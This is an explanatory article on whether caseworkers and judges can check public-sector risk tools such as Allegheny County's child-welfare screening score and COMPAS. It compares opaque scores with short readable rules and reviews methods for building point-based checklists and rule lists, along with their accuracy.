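# Readable rules or opaque scores: can caseworkers check public-sector risk tools?

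## What does a caseworker see when a risk tool is used?

A risk tool is a procedure that estimates how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome. Some agencies write the procedure by hand, and others have a computer learn it from past records. Child-protection agencies use risk tools to help decide which families to investigate. Benefits offices use them to pick claims for review, and employment services use them to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Police forces use them to rank people or places, and courts use them to help decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail.

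In most of these settings a member of staff still makes the decision, at least formally. Whether they can do more than accept or ignore the tool's result depends a good deal on what the agency shows them on the screen. Advocates of readable tools argue that staff can check a result if they can see the short rule behind it, but can only trust or ignore a number shown on its own. A real example makes this argument easier to judge, and there is a lot of research on the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which covers the Pittsburgh area.

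### One report, from the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about a pupil who keeps coming to school hungry, and the county files the call as a general protective services referral. Pennsylvania law lets a county either investigate such a referral ("screen it in") or dismiss it ("screen it out"). *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes how the county processes these calls. A call screener records the incident, the allegations, and the names of the child, the alleged perpetrator and anyone else involved. The screening unit confirms these details with the caller and against official data, adds any missing household members, and looks up every name in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from several public services.

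The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county has used since 2016. The tool scores the referral from 1 to 20. It predicts whether a judge will order the child removed from home within two years of the report.

The screener does not always see the number. Under the rules in force in April 2024, the display depends on the score and on the ages of the children:

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
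|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" in place of the number | Investigate |
| 18–20 | All 16 or older | The number | None |
| 13–17 | Any ages | The number | None |
| 1–12 | At least one under 7 | The number | None |
| 1–12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" in place of the number | Dismiss |

A protocol enters a default decision in the software before anyone has decided. Intake supervisors can change the default, and the department reports that they regularly do. Even in the tool's early years, when the county labelled scores of 18 and above "mandatory screen-ins", a supervisor could overrule the label.

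If the county investigates, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The department withholds it to keep it from influencing later decisions to open a case or remove a child. This also means that only the screener and the supervisor on the case could notice a mistake in the score. Their unit makes more than 80 decisions a day, often before anyone from the county has met the family.

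### How the number comes about

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version of the tool, which some of the researchers helped to build. They started with 76,964 referral records from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child on each report. Each record had about 800 variables on the people named, covering demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, county jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health. The researchers could only learn about removals that followed an investigation, so they used the 46,503 records that the county had screened in.

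From the 800 variables they kept 71 and fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇₁x₇₁

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each x is a recorded fact, such as a count of earlier referrals. Each b is the weight the fitting procedure gave that fact, and p is the estimated probability of removal if the county investigates. The developers then sorted the estimates from lowest to highest and divided them into twenty equal-sized bands, scored 1 to 20. A score of 18 or more therefore marks the riskiest 15% of calls.

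The score is a rank, which is easy to forget. A score of 20 does not mean that removal is certain, or that it is twice as likely as at 10. Two families who both score 19 can differ more in estimated risk than a family at 6 and a family at 10. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody derived the twenty-band scale from a principle, and they were reconsidering it when they wrote.

The tool predicts removal from home, a more carefully chosen target. Court records show whether a removal took place, and the researchers regard removal as a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Screeners also do not decide on removals, so they cannot make the tool's prediction come true through their own later decisions. An early version also scored the chance that someone would report the family again after a dismissal. The county dropped that score because people report families repeatedly for many reasons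 that give the agency no cause to step in.

The tool uses only administrative data about the people on the referral, so its formula includes nothing the teacher said about the hungry pupil. The screener's own judgment is based largely on the allegation. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may miss an acute incident that calls for an immediate visit. The allegation is a clear case of omitted information, meaning relevant facts that the user knows but the tool did not use.

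### Four things a screen can show

Suppose the teacher's report comes out at 17, just below the high-risk protocol. The county could present that result in several ways. (The family's details below are invented.)

A risk tool could show the caseworker only a number, such as "17". This bare score is the clearest example of an opaque score, a result that comes without usable information on how the tool reached it. Allegheny's protocols are opaque in the same sense, and they give slightly less information than a number would, because a family scoring 18 and a family scoring 20 get the same label.

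The county could add an explanation of which inputs drove the score or what would have changed it. The screen might list "four earlier referrals" and "parent recently in jail" as the main contributors, or show that the score would have been 13 with only one earlier referral. This gives the screener something to look into, but she still cannot work out the 17 herself, because the explanation covers only a few inputs and does not show the rest of the calculation.

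A caseworker could check the result herself if the tool were a readable rule set, a short list of conditions or points that she can apply by hand to reach the same result. For example, a list might give two points for a referral in the past year and one for a child under three, among other items, and call for an investigation at four points or more. Developers can write such a list from experience or derive it from data. The closest tools in wide use are forms that caseworkers fill in by hand, such as the Structured Decision Making risk tool. About two thirds of US states use a version of it. Such a form is fully readable only if the caseworker can also see how the answers add up to the result.

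The last option, a record view, gives no estimate. It shows the stored facts of a case, such as the four earlier referrals with their dates and sources, and the screener draws her own conclusion. Allegheny's staff worked roughly this way before 2016. They had no assessment tool, but they could open records on child welfare, mental health, drug and alcohol treatment and homelessness, and the county required them to review what was relevant. Chouldechova and colleagues estimate that reading the full history of everyone named on a call could take hours. The county also couldn't ensure that two screeners gave the same fact the same weight, so a father's recent criminal record might decide one case and go unmentioned in the next. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners in those years investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of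 the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means risk as the tool would have scored it, so the comparison assumes that the tool is roughly right.

An agency can combine these displays, and the most natural pairing is probably a score next to a record view. But seeing both is not enough to show a screener which records affected the score.

### A hidden model and a complex model

A risk tool can be opaque to the people who use it even when its mathematics is simple. The first Allegheny model used logistic regression, one of the simplest methods of statistical prediction, which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through one fixed curve. Anyone with the 71 facts, the 71 weights, the constant and the 19 cut-offs between bands could reproduce a family's score in a spreadsheet. The screener's display showed only the result of that calculation. In interviews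 that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites, screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them.

In April 2017 the research team began to rebuild the tool and tried several replacements, including a logistic regression on all of the roughly 800 variables, a random forest that combines the predictions of 500 decision trees, and an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees. A patient expert could follow some of these models much further than others. But if the county had swapped one for another and kept the scale, the screener would still have seen a number from 1 to 20.

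The model limits what an agency can show caseworkers, since nobody can condense 1,000 decision trees into a rule that fits on the back of a card without changing the tool or losing part of it. Within that limit, the agency decides how much to show, and it can provide explanations and records with a complex model or hide even a simple one completely.

Disclosure alone does not solve the problem either. If Allegheny had printed all 71 weights beside every score, the screener would have had complete information but no time to use it. This is why the definition of an opaque score refers to *usable* information. The department plans a training module for new staff on how the tool works, which could help. It is also considering replacing the single score with separate scores for different outcomes. Screeners would then know more about what the tool predicts, but still not why it made those predictions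 for a particular family.

The protocols use an odd mixture of readable and hidden conditions to produce a default. A screener who knows the policy can check the age conditions, for example by confirming that the youngest child is seven, but she can't check the score condition.

### Checking, deferring and overriding

In a case-level audit, a user checks whether the inputs behind one result are true, whether the tool applied its rule correctly, and whether the result fits the case. Suppose the screen shows a low-risk protocol for the teacher's report, and the screener notices that the household list leaves out a four-year-old brother. With a child under seven in the home, the default to dismiss should not have appeared. She could find this false input because she knew the age condition. If the hidden score had counted a referral that belonged to another family with the same surname, she could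 not have detected the error from the label.

Deference means accepting a result without checking it. A screener defers if she sees "high-risk protocol" and sends the family to investigation without opening any records, even if her decision is a good one. A colleague who reads the records and then agrees with the tool has not deferred, but the county's log would record the same click for both.

An override is any decision that departs from the tool's result. A supervisor who dismisses a high-risk referral because she thinks the caller is a vindictive ex-partner has overridden the tool, whether or not she is right about the caller. An override is corrective only if the tool's result was wrong, as when she dismisses the referral because she finds that the jail record that raised the score belongs to a different man. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that staff are catching errors,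 since they may be adding errors of their own.

It is harder than it looks to establish that a tool's output is "in fact wrong". A single case can show that an input was false or a rule was misapplied, but it usually can't show that a probability estimate was wrong. If the tool gives a 30% chance that a child will be removed from home and the child stays, the estimate may still have been sound, because seven in ten such children should stay at home.

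Someone has to run a system-level audit to judge the estimates themselves, examining many results for error rates, group differences or a badly chosen target. Public agencies hold more data on poor families because those families use public services, and Chouldechova and colleagues worry that a tool using such data may flag them more often. A screener could confirm every fact in the teacher's case and see no sign of this problem.

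### Federal money for more of these tools

Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas have adopted decision aids broadly similar to Allegheny County's, and the US government is now paying for state-level versions. According to the Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026), the aim is to scale up uses that counties have already tested.

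The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), funding notice HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037, offers $6 million in total for ten expected awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each, over three years. Only state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies may apply. The areas of particular interest include decisions at hotline intake, systems that flag high-risk cases during an investigation, and risk scores for quality assurance. Part of the stated justification is that many older manual tools predict poorly.

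The notice requires applicants to explain how they will re-examine the weights of the variables over time, and how they will set and review risk thresholds, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". They must also promote transparency and community trust. It does not require grantees to show caseworkers the inputs or weights behind a score. The word "explainability" appears once, in a list of ethical matters on which applicants should describe their experience, and is missing from the matching criterion reviewers use to award points. A state could meet every condition by showing caseworkers a display like Allegheny's, or only a number. The notice therefore provides for overrides but lets each agency decide what information caseworkers get for a case-level audit.

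StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, lists the federal grant winners: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, with a planned start on September 30, 2026. Nebraska intends to build and maintain its own platform instead of buying a proprietary one, which Nebraska DHHS presents as a gain in transparency in *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). The platform may well be more transparent to the agency's own analysts, who will not have to ask a vendor for the weights. Whether caseworkers can also see the weights will depend on how the state designs their screen, which it has not yet built.

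## Why might readable rules let a caseworker check a tool?

Suppose an agency that has yet to design its screen decides to show caseworkers a short readable rule, along with the stored facts that went into it. Advocates expect staff to be able to check each result for themselves. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The caseworker can see the inputs behind the result.
2. She can compare those inputs with the record.
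3. She can recompute the result by hand.
4. She knows which facts the rule already counts, and therefore which facts it leaves out.
5. So she can say what is wrong with a result, and often what the result should have been.

An agency can easily meet some of these premises but not others. A record view lets a caseworker compare facts with their sources but gives her nothing to recompute. Recomputing is the most demanding premise because it limits how long the rule can be. Researchers call a model "simulatable" if a person can work through it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) specifies that someone with the input data and the model's parameters should be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time, though it concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the same test to decision trees by limiting their depth. On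 a busy hotline, a reasonable time is probably a few minutes at most, which rules out the 71 weights of Allegheny's first model.

### One incident, counted twice

Here is an invented rule for a child-protection hotline:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more reports about the family in the past 24 months, including today's | 2 |
| A parent has had an earlier case with the agency | 2 |
| A child under four lives in the home | 1 |

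The agency investigates at 4 points or more. Its instructions add that several calls about one incident count as one report.

A family scores 5 points, which means all three conditions apply. The screener opens the two reports, today's call from a teacher and yesterday's report from the school nurse, and sees that both describe the same bruise on the same boy. The software counted two reports where the instructions allow only one, so the score should drop by 2 points to 3. That changes the default from "investigate" to "dismiss". The screener can explain the correction in one line of the log, and her supervisor can confirm it by opening the same two reports.

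If the screen had shown only "17 out of 20", the caseworker might still have noticed that two calls described one bruise, provided she had access to the records. But she could not have told whether the tool had counted both calls, or whether the score without the duplicate would be 16 or 9. She would have had to guess whether to lower the score, and by how much.

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, had this problem with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts and parole boards use. Its maker, Northpointe, treats the weights as a trade secret. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that a parole board refused to release him in July 2016, citing his high score for prison misconduct. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but an evaluator had answered "yes" to question 19 on his form: "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?"

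Rodríguez could see the false input and had a record that disproved it, but he could not recompute the score. So he compared results with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19. Another man was reassessed with only that answer changed, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This was strong evidence that the answer mattered, but Rodríguez had it only because he had been in prison long enough to know people with similar histories. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, conclude from his case that people need to see the scoring as well as the data. But the magazine reports that even after a prison official agreed in writing that the answer should change, nobody issued a new score, and Rodríguez faced the board again in January 2017 with the old one.

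### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the wider case for readable tools in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls a model a "black box" if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. COMPAS appears to be a black box only because it is secret. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could read it if the company released it.

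Developers often explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation cannot be perfect, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even a close imitation may rely on different facts. A tool might use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in American data, and the imitation might reproduce its predictions from race. A caseworker who relied on that explanation would check information that the tool never used.

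This objection is weaker against a simple model such as Allegheny's first, because the county could list exactly how much each fact contributed to the score. The obstacle would be the length of that list.

Rudin's point about outside information applies to simple and complex models alike. COMPAS scores do not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to combine it with the score themselves. Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. Rudin and colleagues mention a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences and received the lowest possible score, 1. A judge who assumed the score already reflected the kidnapping charge would badly misread it. With a readable rule, the judge could see that the charge was not included.

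A tool with more inputs is also more likely to contain an error. COMPAS uses more than 130 items. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, the figure is about 73% for a form with 130 entries and about 3% for a rule with three inputs. A caseworker checking a short rule therefore has fewer entries to check and is likely to find fewer errors.

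Her alternative is a list of rules that an algorithm derived from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On those data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone who knows a defendant's age, sex and criminal record could work out its prediction in seconds.

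### Checking the sum and checking the prediction

Rudin wants explanations to be faithful to the model. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) think faithfulness matters much less for a single decision. In their view, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer itself.

In their example, a computer claims that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and the user must decide whether to agree. Without an explanation, she can trust the claim, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the computer draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. The drawing doesn't have to reflect how the computer found the path. Because checking takes much less effort than solving, the user and the computer together can do better than either alone, even if the computer is wrong more often than the user.

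Most explanations of risk tools don't let a caseworker verify the prediction. A list of the facts that pushed a score up describes how the tool reached its prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. Fok and Weld sort 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. It did in five, and these were also the only five in which they credit the explanation with making the person and the AI together do better than either alone. This match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because they did the sorting themselves and proposed the theory to explain these results.

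They also count the weights of readable models among the explanations that usually fail to allow verification. Whether that is a problem for the invented rule depends on what a screener looking at the 5 wants to check. She could be asking whether the rule really gives this family 5 points, or whether the agency should really investigate the family. The readable rule lets her answer the first question completely, because she can verify the sum as easily as the path through the maze. It barely helps with the second, because no one can look up what will happen to the boy.

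So a narrower argument for readable rules still holds. They let staff verify that the agency applied its own policy to true facts, which matters a good deal to a family facing an investigation because a bruise was counted twice. A screener who strikes out the duplicate also gets a replacement score immediately, whereas in Fok and Weld's account, a user who rejects an answer because its explanation looks wrong usually has to solve the problem from scratch.

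However, finding an error in a tool's output doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. Fok and Weld note that a path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall. Similarly, correcting the 5 to a 3 shows that the rule gives no ground for investigating, but the boy may still be unsafe, and the screener still has to decide what to make of the bruise.

### A fact the rule leaves out, and a rule that predicts the wrong thing

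The double-counted report is a false input. Two changes to the story produce errors of other kinds.

Suppose the family correctly scores 3, and the teacher mentions that the mother's former partner moved back in last weekend after serving a prison sentence for injuring the boy. The rule has no condition about adults in the home. A screener who has read the rule knows that the 3 does not include the partner's return, so she can add it without counting it twice. The rule also gives her a rough scale for this, because the family is one point below the threshold and having a toddler in the house adds one point. She only has to judge whether a violent man's return matters at least as much as having a toddler in the house.

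If the caseworker saw only a score of 17, she would not know where to start checking it. Allegheny's tool draws on county jail records, so the score might already include the partner's history, or might omit it because he was not on the household list when the screener ran the tool. She could easily count it twice or leave it out. In either case, she knows the missing fact only because the teacher told her, and reading the rule would not supply it.

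Now suppose the inputs are true and the screener knows of nothing that the rule has missed, but the developers chose the points based on which families had another report within two years. Repeat reports are a poor stand-in for harm, which is why Allegheny dropped its own score for them. The screener opens the records, adds up the points, gets 5 and confirms the result. Each condition looks like a sensible sign of danger, and nothing in the rule shows that the points predict repeat reports.

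If the agency printed the target at the top of the rule, a caseworker might at least become suspicious, but only a system-level audit would show how far off the points were.

Both problems appear in a dispute over parole in Louisiana. According to Route Fifty (2025), the state developed a risk tool about a decade earlier to help prison officials choose classes and counselling for prisoners. Under a new law, the state uses it to restrict parole. Opponents complain that the law ignores what prisoners have done to improve themselves, and a list of the tool's inputs would show that omission. The change of purpose is harder to find that way, because the inputs could be identical before and after the law. One of the tool's creators had to say publicly that it was never meant to keep people in prison.

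### When does checking do more good than harm?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that separate a problem from normal operation. Screeners, like anyone doing such a task, will catch some real errors and raise some false alarms, so a count of the errors they catch doesn't fully measure how well they check a tool.

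Let N be the number of results and W the number that are wrong, meaning that a reviewer with all the relevant facts would have made the other decision. Let c be the share of wrong results that staff catch, and f the share of correct results that they overturn by mistake. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the net benefit of checking is:

net benefit = c × W − f × (N − W)

Checking helps when this number is above zero. The following figures are illustrative and assume 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong:

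| How staff treat the results | Wrong results caught | Correct results overturned | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch 50% of errors, overturn 3% of correct results | 50 | 27 | +23 |
| Catch 50% of errors, overturn 9% of correct results | 50 | 81 | −31 |
| Override 10% of all results at random | 10 | 90 | −80 |

Staff in the two middle rows are equally good at finding errors and differ only in how many of the 900 correct results they overturn. With these numbers, a team that catches half the errors adds more errors than it fixes once it overturns more than about 5.6% of the correct results.

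Overrides are less likely to improve results overall as the tool gets more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 results were wrong, the team in the second row would catch 10 errors and overturn about 29 correct results, so an agency with a very accurate tool might do better to discourage overrides. The answer can also change if catching an error and losing a correct result don't matter equally. If each caught error counted twice as much as each correct result lost, the team in the third row would move from −31 to +19. The formula also leaves out the hours staff spend checking.

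Advocates of readable rules expect staff to catch more errors (a higher c) because the rule shows where to look. They also expect fewer mistaken overrides (a lower f), because a screener who must name the false input or the missing fact will less often act on a vague feeling. A badly chosen target limits how many errors she can catch. If it caused 60 of the 100 wrong results, a screener who read the rule and the records perfectly would catch only the other 40.

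### What critics say

A caseworker can read that an earlier case counts for 2 points and a toddler for 1 without knowing whether those weights are right. She can't find out from her own cases, and her intuition may be worse than the developers' data. An agency therefore should not present a readable rule as one that its staff have validated. Publishing the rule does make it easier for somebody else to test the weights. Rudin and colleagues could measure the error rates of a one-line rule based on age because they knew exactly what the rule was. They could only partly reconstruct COMPAS, and they admit that nobody outside the company can confirm their reconstruction.

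Reasons can also persuade people without informing them. "Two or more reports in 24 months" sounds like a good reason to investigate, and a busy screener may feel she has checked the result once she has read the rule. Fok and Weld cite research in which adding an explanation increased trust, whatever its quality. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people relied more on an AI's answers when they came with AI-written explanations, and they also missed more of its errors. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that users looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan they were supposed to judge, which may be one way this happens.

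Those systems explained recommendations in ways that a user could not necessarily recompute, so a three-line rule might do better. But users may not check a tool even when they can. In July 2017 a San Francisco judge released a 19-year-old facing a gun charge, following the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score built from nine factors. Five days later a photographer was shot dead, and prosecutors accused the released man of taking part in the robbery that led to the killing. He pleaded not guilty. WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) reports that staff at the non-profit running the tool had apparently miscalculated the man's earlier days in jail, which made the score wrong. In principle the judge had the man's criminal record as well as the score.

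Rudin and colleagues describe this scoring system as very simple and use the case to show that data errors affect transparent tools too. A person with the record and the nine factors could have found the mistake, but nobody caught it before the release. One Los Angeles prosecutor told the reporter that judges find it hard to go against a tool "couched in science". An agency might reduce the danger by showing the source record next to each condition and asking the screener to confirm each one, though she could still tick the boxes without looking.

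In *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022) raise the more political objection that explanations of contested decisions are themselves contested. Governments often face what they call wicked problems, where the facts are ambiguous and people disagree about what a good solution would be. Whoever explains the tool has to choose what to simplify and what to stress, and opponents can dispute those choices. SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, linked personal data from several public agencies and identified whole neighbourhoods as potentially fraudulent. The way it selected groups could be explained, but people still objected because anyone could become a suspect. De Bruijn and colleagues expect explanations to settle fewer disputes as the setting becomes more political and the consequences more serious.

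Child protection surely belongs among the political and serious cases. But de Bruijn and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the public will accept a decision, while the screener has a narrower question to answer, such as whether two calls describe the same bruise. People who disagree about whether the agency should score families at all can still agree on the answer. They can then argue openly about the rule, for instance about whether a parent's earlier case should count if the agency found nothing wrong.

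Screeners will still have to deal with some of the dispute. If the teacher had called about a second bruise a week after the first, someone would have to decide whether the two bruises counted as one incident or two. The written rule would not settle this, and the family's score would be 3 or 5 depending on the answer.

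## How are readable rules built, and what accuracy do they give up?

The points in the hotline rule were invented. An agency that wants real ones can derive them from its own past cases with free statistical software. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, call their method "select, regress and round". It produces a weighted checklist. Each item x is 1 if it applies to the case and 0 if it doesn't, each weight w is a small whole number, and the score z is the sum:

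z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The analyst sets two limits in advance, the number of inputs (k) and the largest weight (M), and then takes three steps:

1. Select. Starting from nothing, add whichever input most improves the fit, then the next, until there are k.
2. Regress. Fit a logistic regression, the method behind Allegheny's first tool, to those inputs alone. This gives each input a decimal weight β.
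3. Round. Rescale the weights so that the largest becomes M, and round each to the nearest whole number:

wⱼ = round(M × βⱼ / largest |β|)

If a regression gives three inputs weights of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, and M is 3, the analyst multiplies each weight by 3/1.2 = 2.5 so that the largest becomes 3. The results are 3, 1.25 and −0.75, which round to 3, 1 and −1. The checklist now gives the second and third inputs equal strength in opposite directions, although the second input's regression weight was two thirds larger in absolute terms. An input with a weight of 0.15 would have rounded to 0 and dropped off the checklist.

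This crude-looking method gives up surprisingly little accuracy. Jung and colleagues tried it on 21 public data sets, on subjects from credit applications to heart disease. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it (guessing scores 50%). Checklists with five inputs and weights from −3 to 3 averaged 87%, about the same as a logistic regression on all the inputs. Rounding alone lowered AUC by less than one percentage point. A random forest, which can pick up patterns that no weighted sum expresses, reached 92%.

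Their explanation treats simplification as random noise added to the full model's scores. If γ is the variance of that noise divided by the variance of the scores among cases with the same outcome, and the scores follow a normal distribution, then

AUC of the checklist = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the 21 data sets γ averaged 0.22, which would lower an AUC of 90% to about 88%.

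### A bail rule with two inputs

Jung and colleagues then applied the method to 165,000 non-violent cases that a large urban prosecutor's office brought between 2010 and 2015. In each case a judge either released the defendant without bail or set bail, which many defendants could not pay. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. The data included 64 facts about each case.

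The procedure first chose five inputs: age, earlier missed court dates, type of charge, type of defence lawyer and unstable housing. Unstable housing earned 3 points, as many as a string of missed court dates, and the researchers worried about the effect on poor defendants. After talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, they kept only age and missed dates:

| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
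|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

If courts released everyone with 3 points or fewer, they would release 79% of defendants, compared with the 69% that judges released. An estimated 13.0% would miss a court date, against 13.3% under the judges. Across the possible thresholds, the two-input rule performed almost identically to a random forest with all 64 inputs. For nearly all of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases, some statistical rule would have released more people, with fewer of them missing court. Part of the advantage comes from consistency, since some judges released over 90% of defendants and others about half.

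These estimates depend on outcomes that nobody observed. If a judge set bail for a defendant whom the rule would release, the data cannot show whether he would have come to court if released. So the researchers trained a model on a separate third of the cases to predict missed court dates under either decision. In the final third, they used the real outcome when the judge's decision matched the rule's, and the model's prediction when it didn't.

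This estimate is wrong if judges acted on predictive facts missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner in court. To check, the researchers repeated the estimate judge by judge and got 12–14% each time, even for judges who agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, where most outcomes were observed rather than predicted. They also simulated a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and doubled or halved the odds of a missed court date. The estimates typically moved by half a percentage point, and by about one point when they tripled the odds instead. The comparison with complex models is probably more reliable than the one with judges, because errors in the predicted outcomes affect simple rules and complex models in much the same way. The judges in these data had no such score, so the study can't show how they would have used one.

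### Searching for the best short rule

Select-regress-round comes with no guarantee. Some other choice of inputs and whole numbers might do better, and the analyst would never know.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, offer a guarantee for rule lists, in which the first condition that fits a case decides it. Their program, CORELS, produced the Florida list that Rudin proposes as an alternative to COMPAS. It minimises

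share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule is added only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in each Florida training set. The program builds lists one rule at a time and drops any partial list that provably cannot lead to a better list than the best so far. Once it has examined or ruled out every possible list, it has proved that the best one found is optimal. On the Florida data, the search took about a minute.

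The certificate of optimality means that no other list built from the same candidate conditions balances errors and length better on the training data. It doesn't guarantee that the list is accurate for new defendants or that the developers chose a sensible target. When Angelino and colleagues trained the program on ten overlapping portions of the data, they got two main versions of the list. The more common one predicted no new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three earlier offences, and the other predicted a new charge for them.

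Learned point scores look just like Jung's checklists, but the computer searches over whole-number weights directly instead of rounding at the end. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) describes a method called SLIM, which minimises the error rate plus a small penalty for each input. If the solver finishes, the score is the best of its kind on the training data. If it runs out of time, it reports how far the score could be from the best.

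A related method, RiskSLIM, is designed to produce accurate probabilities. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), which presents it, warns that rounding can spoil a score's calibration in ways that are hard to repair. In a calibrated tool, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. Jung and colleagues assign each total score the outcome frequency they observed among past cases with that total. This should help, but their probabilities still differed from a full regression's by about 6 percentage points on average.

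The longer search seems to improve yes-or-no accuracy little. Jung and colleagues gave SLIM up to six hours per model, which was enough to prove the model optimal on only seven of the 21 data sets. Both methods averaged 86% accuracy, and their results were nearly identical even on those seven. A proof of optimality may be more useful in a procurement dispute, because an agency that says no short rule could match a vendor's model has a weak case if nobody has searched for one.

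### How large is the gap on public-sector data?

Catalonia's prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009, partly to inform parole decisions. An outside audit recommended replacing it with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built a SLIM point score instead and tested both models on 1,881 people released in 2019. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares CatBoost with a decision tree four levels deep, using German jobseekers' records. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) covers a model that picks the 100 people most likely to become homeless within a year.

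| Outcome | Readable model | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New charge, Florida | Rule list | COMPAS | Accuracy | 66.5% against 66.0% |
| Return to prison, Catalonia | Point score | CatBoost | Balanced accuracy | 70.0% against 70.7% |
| Long-term unemployment, Germany | Four-level tree | CatBoost | R² (variation explained) | Tree 5% lower |
| Homelessness | "Previously homeless" | Random forest | Share of the 100 who became homeless | About 17% against 20% |

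The Florida tie is between two weak predictors. Always predicting no new charge would be right for 54% of defendants. Angelino and colleagues also found no significant difference between their lists and random forests on these data.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of returning prisoners a model flags and the share of the others it clears. The gap in Catalonia was small because CatBoost missed fewer of those who returned (12%, against 17% for the point score) but wrongly flagged more of the others (47%, against 43%). RisCanvi had a balanced accuracy of only 55.3%. Singh and Castillo had 17 times as many labelled releases as RisCanvi's developers, and the better data mattered far more than the choice between a simple and a complex model.

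In Germany, the decision tree fits on one sheet of paper and would find between 1% and 8% fewer of the jobseekers most in need than a more complex model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues model whether an agency gains more from better predictions or from screening more people. They find that, over the range where most current tools operate, a small increase in the number screened helps at least as much as an equal improvement in R². An employment office could therefore make up for a simpler rule by interviewing a few more people, if it can afford to. This reasoning assumes that unnecessary screening does no harm, so it doesn't apply to child-protection investigations.

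The homelessness study shows the clearest loss of accuracy from using a readable rule, but that rule had only one line. Ordinary logistic regression did about as well as the random forest, which suggests that the gain in accuracy came from using more facts rather than a more complicated model. A five-item checklist might have closed much of the gap.

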